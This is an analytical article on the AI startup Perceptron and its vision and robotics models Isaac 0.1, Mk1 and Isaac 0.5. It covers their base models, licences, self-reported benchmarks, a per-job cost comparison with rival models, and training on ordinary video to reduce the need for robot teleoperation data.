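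The model has only 2 billion parameters, which makes it cheap to run and small enough for devices outside a data centre. Perceptron's *Isaac 0.1* claims that the model matches or beats models more than 50 times its size, which means over 100 billion parameters. That is believable for pointing at objects or reading small text, where a specialised model can do well, but it would not be for general knowledge or reasoning.

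Openflows' *Perceptron Isaac-0.1* lists Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B as Isaac's base model for text and Google's SigLIP2 as its base model for images. Most of Isaac's parameters therefore started out in those models, which Perceptron joined and trained for its own tasks. This is much closer to late fusion than to Chameleon's early fusion. Aghajanyan may still have preferred the Chameleon method, but with Perceptron's budget it made sense to start with models that Alibaba and Google had already paid to train.

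Perceptron calls Isaac 0.1 open source, though the licence on its *Isaac-0.1* page bars commercial use. Companies that want to use the model in a product have to buy a separate licence. In December 2025 Perceptron released a preview of Isaac 0.2, which adds reasoning and can start answering in under a fifth of a second.

### Mk1 and its test results

Perceptron followed with Mk1 in May 2026 and keeps its weights closed. The model processes video at up to two frames per second and tracks objects even while they are briefly hidden. A user can ask when an event happens in a recording and get back time codes, which helps with tasks like cutting highlights from a match. The model also reads analogue gauges and counts objects in crowded scenes.

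The model can work with about 32,000 tokens at a time, so software has to divide long recordings into pieces. The frame rate of two frames per second is another limit. VentureBeat gives the example of judging whether a basketball player released a shot before the buzzer. Many close calls depend on less than the half second between frames.

Perceptron's own benchmark results are strong:

- On EmbSpatialBench, a test of spatial reasoning, Mk1 scored 85.1. Google's Robotics-ER 1.5 scored 78.4 and a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba about 84.5.
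- On RefSpatialBench, which tests whether a model can find what a phrase refers to, it scored 72.4. A model listed as GPT-5m, apparently GPT-5 mini, scored 9.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.2.
- On the hard questions of EgoSchema, a video test, it scored 41.4. It tied with the same Alibaba model and beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 25.0.

Perceptron's most impressive-looking result, its huge lead on RefSpatialBench, probably reflects its training more than a better ability to see. Perceptron trained its models to point at things precisely, and general-purpose models may not have had much practice at it. Some of the rivals in these comparisons were also small, cheap models. Alibaba's model is the more serious competitor, since it tied with Mk1 on one test and came within a point on another. Perceptron was ahead of the American labs on these tests but had almost no lead over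 Alibaba, whose technology it had used for Isaac 0.1.

There is little independent evidence of how well Mk1 performs. VentureBeat's reporter uploaded a 1906 film of skyscraper construction in New York, and Mk1 described it correctly and dated it to the early 1900s. This single test does not show whether the model can find defects on a production line all day without raising false alarms.

There is also little public evidence that Perceptron has customers. VentureBeat describes early adopters that clip sports highlights, prepare robot training data, check products in factories and build assistants for smart glasses, but names none of them. fal's *Isaac 0.1* announces a partnership with Perceptron, but fal hosts the model for others to use, which makes it a distributor rather than a customer. On 2 December 2026, Perceptron's listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace had no customer reviews. That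 proves little, because customers can also buy directly from Perceptron, and industrial buyers often keep their suppliers private.

### What a video job costs

Price is easier to check. Mk1 charges $0.15 per million tokens of video and $1.50 per million tokens of analysis, so a job with 100 million tokens of video and 1 million tokens of analysis costs $16.50.

The table compares this with prices from OpenAI's *Pricing*, Google Cloud and Google. The first four models were in the comparison when Mk1 came out, and the last three are newer.

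| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron Mk1 | $0.15 | $1.50 | $16.50 |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10.00 | $135.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 | $212.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 | $26.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $21.20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | $32.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1,050.00 |

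Mk1 was 88% cheaper than GPT-5 and 92% cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so VentureBeat's figure of 80–90% was about right. But it was only 38% cheaper than Flash-Lite. Aghajanyan's claim that visual understanding had been too expensive for most uses therefore holds only if cheap models were too weak for those uses. The EgoSchema result supports his claim, although it is a single test that his own company reported.

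Flagship models have become more expensive, and the newer GPT-6 Astra would cost about 64 times as much as Mk1 for this job. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper new model, would cost less than $5 more than Mk1. OpenAI also halves its prices for batch processing, which suits work that can wait, such as searching an archive. That would bring Luna's cost down to $10.60, less than Mk1's. LLMBase's *Perceptron Mk1* still listed Mk1 at the same price in August. Perceptron's launch results don't include Luna, so they don't show whether a customer would lose any accuracy by switching.

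All these figures depend on every model turning the same video into the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. A model that needed twice as many tokens for each frame would cost twice as much at the same price per token. Customers would do better to compare what each model costs to process an hour of their own footage and how many mistakes it makes.

### Isaac 0.5 and the move into robots

By September 2026 Perceptron had also released Isaac 0.5, a 36-billion-parameter model for controlling robots. It receives pictures, instructions, and the robot's current state and recent actions as one sequence, much as Chameleon received text and images. It can answer in words or produce movements. The model plans a short series of movements at a time and works out the next while the robot performs the current one, so the robot doesn't have to pause.

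The main difficulty in training such models is the shortage of robot data. The best examples come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, but this is slow and expensive. Perceptron's approach is to learn as much as possible from ordinary video, which is plentiful but contains no record of a robot's commands. During training, the model is given a video up to time t and must predict a compact description of what will have changed by a later time, t + Δ. It might predict that a hand has grasped a cup or that a box has moved. The later frames supply the correct answer, so nobody has to label the video by hand.

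Perceptron's *Isaac 0.5* reports how much general video reduces the need for teleoperation data. Perceptron trained versions of the model on different mixtures of data and measured how well each predicted robot actions that were not in its training data. With 1,000 hours of general video, a model needed about 5,900 hours of teleoperation to reach a chosen level of accuracy. With 1 million hours of video, it needed about 28. The thousandfold increase in video therefore cut the teleoperation needed by a factor of about 210, or roughly sixfold for every tenfold increase.

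If this result holds up, it matters a lot for a small company, because video is much cheaper to collect than robot demonstrations. But the researchers measured errors in predicting actions, and a robot can predict most of its movements well and still drop what it is holding. The result also comes from Perceptron's own experiments.

A million hours of video still takes considerable compute to process, and Perceptron used 3 trillion multimodal tokens in all, along with 100,000 hours of robot experience from more than 35 robot systems. Those are large amounts of data for a company with its reported funding, but Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data.

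Isaac 0.5 has a less restrictive licence than Isaac 0.1. Perceptron's *Isaac-0.5* page lists it under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. Few people downloaded the model at first. Its page showed 463 downloads in a month, although robotics is a small field and one download can serve a whole laboratory.

### How far Perceptron depends on larger companies

Isaac 0.5 again starts from a model in Alibaba's Qwen family. Open weights let Perceptron avoid much of the training cost that Axios treated as a barrier for each new company. Alibaba paid for the general training, so Perceptron could spend its own money on video and robots. Like the companies Meijer had in mind, Perceptron builds on someone else's model, but it can change the weights, which a company that rents access to a closed model can't do.

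Perceptron's reliance on Alibaba's published models has two weaknesses. Alibaba could stop publishing its best models, which would leave Perceptron to improve on older ones or pay for much more training itself. Rivals can also download the same weights, so Perceptron's advantage has to come from its data, training methods and knowledge of what industrial customers need.

Large companies are competing in physical AI too. Nvidia offers GR00T N1.7, an open model for humanoid robots trained on more than 20,000 hours of first-person human video. Nvidia found, as Perceptron did, that more human video predictably improves a robot's skills. In early December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* cited a Financial Times report that the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot were moving into physical AI, where Google DeepMind was already active. Perceptron has shown that a small team can build competitive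 models in a field the largest labs had not prioritized, but it has not yet shown that it can stay competitive once they do.
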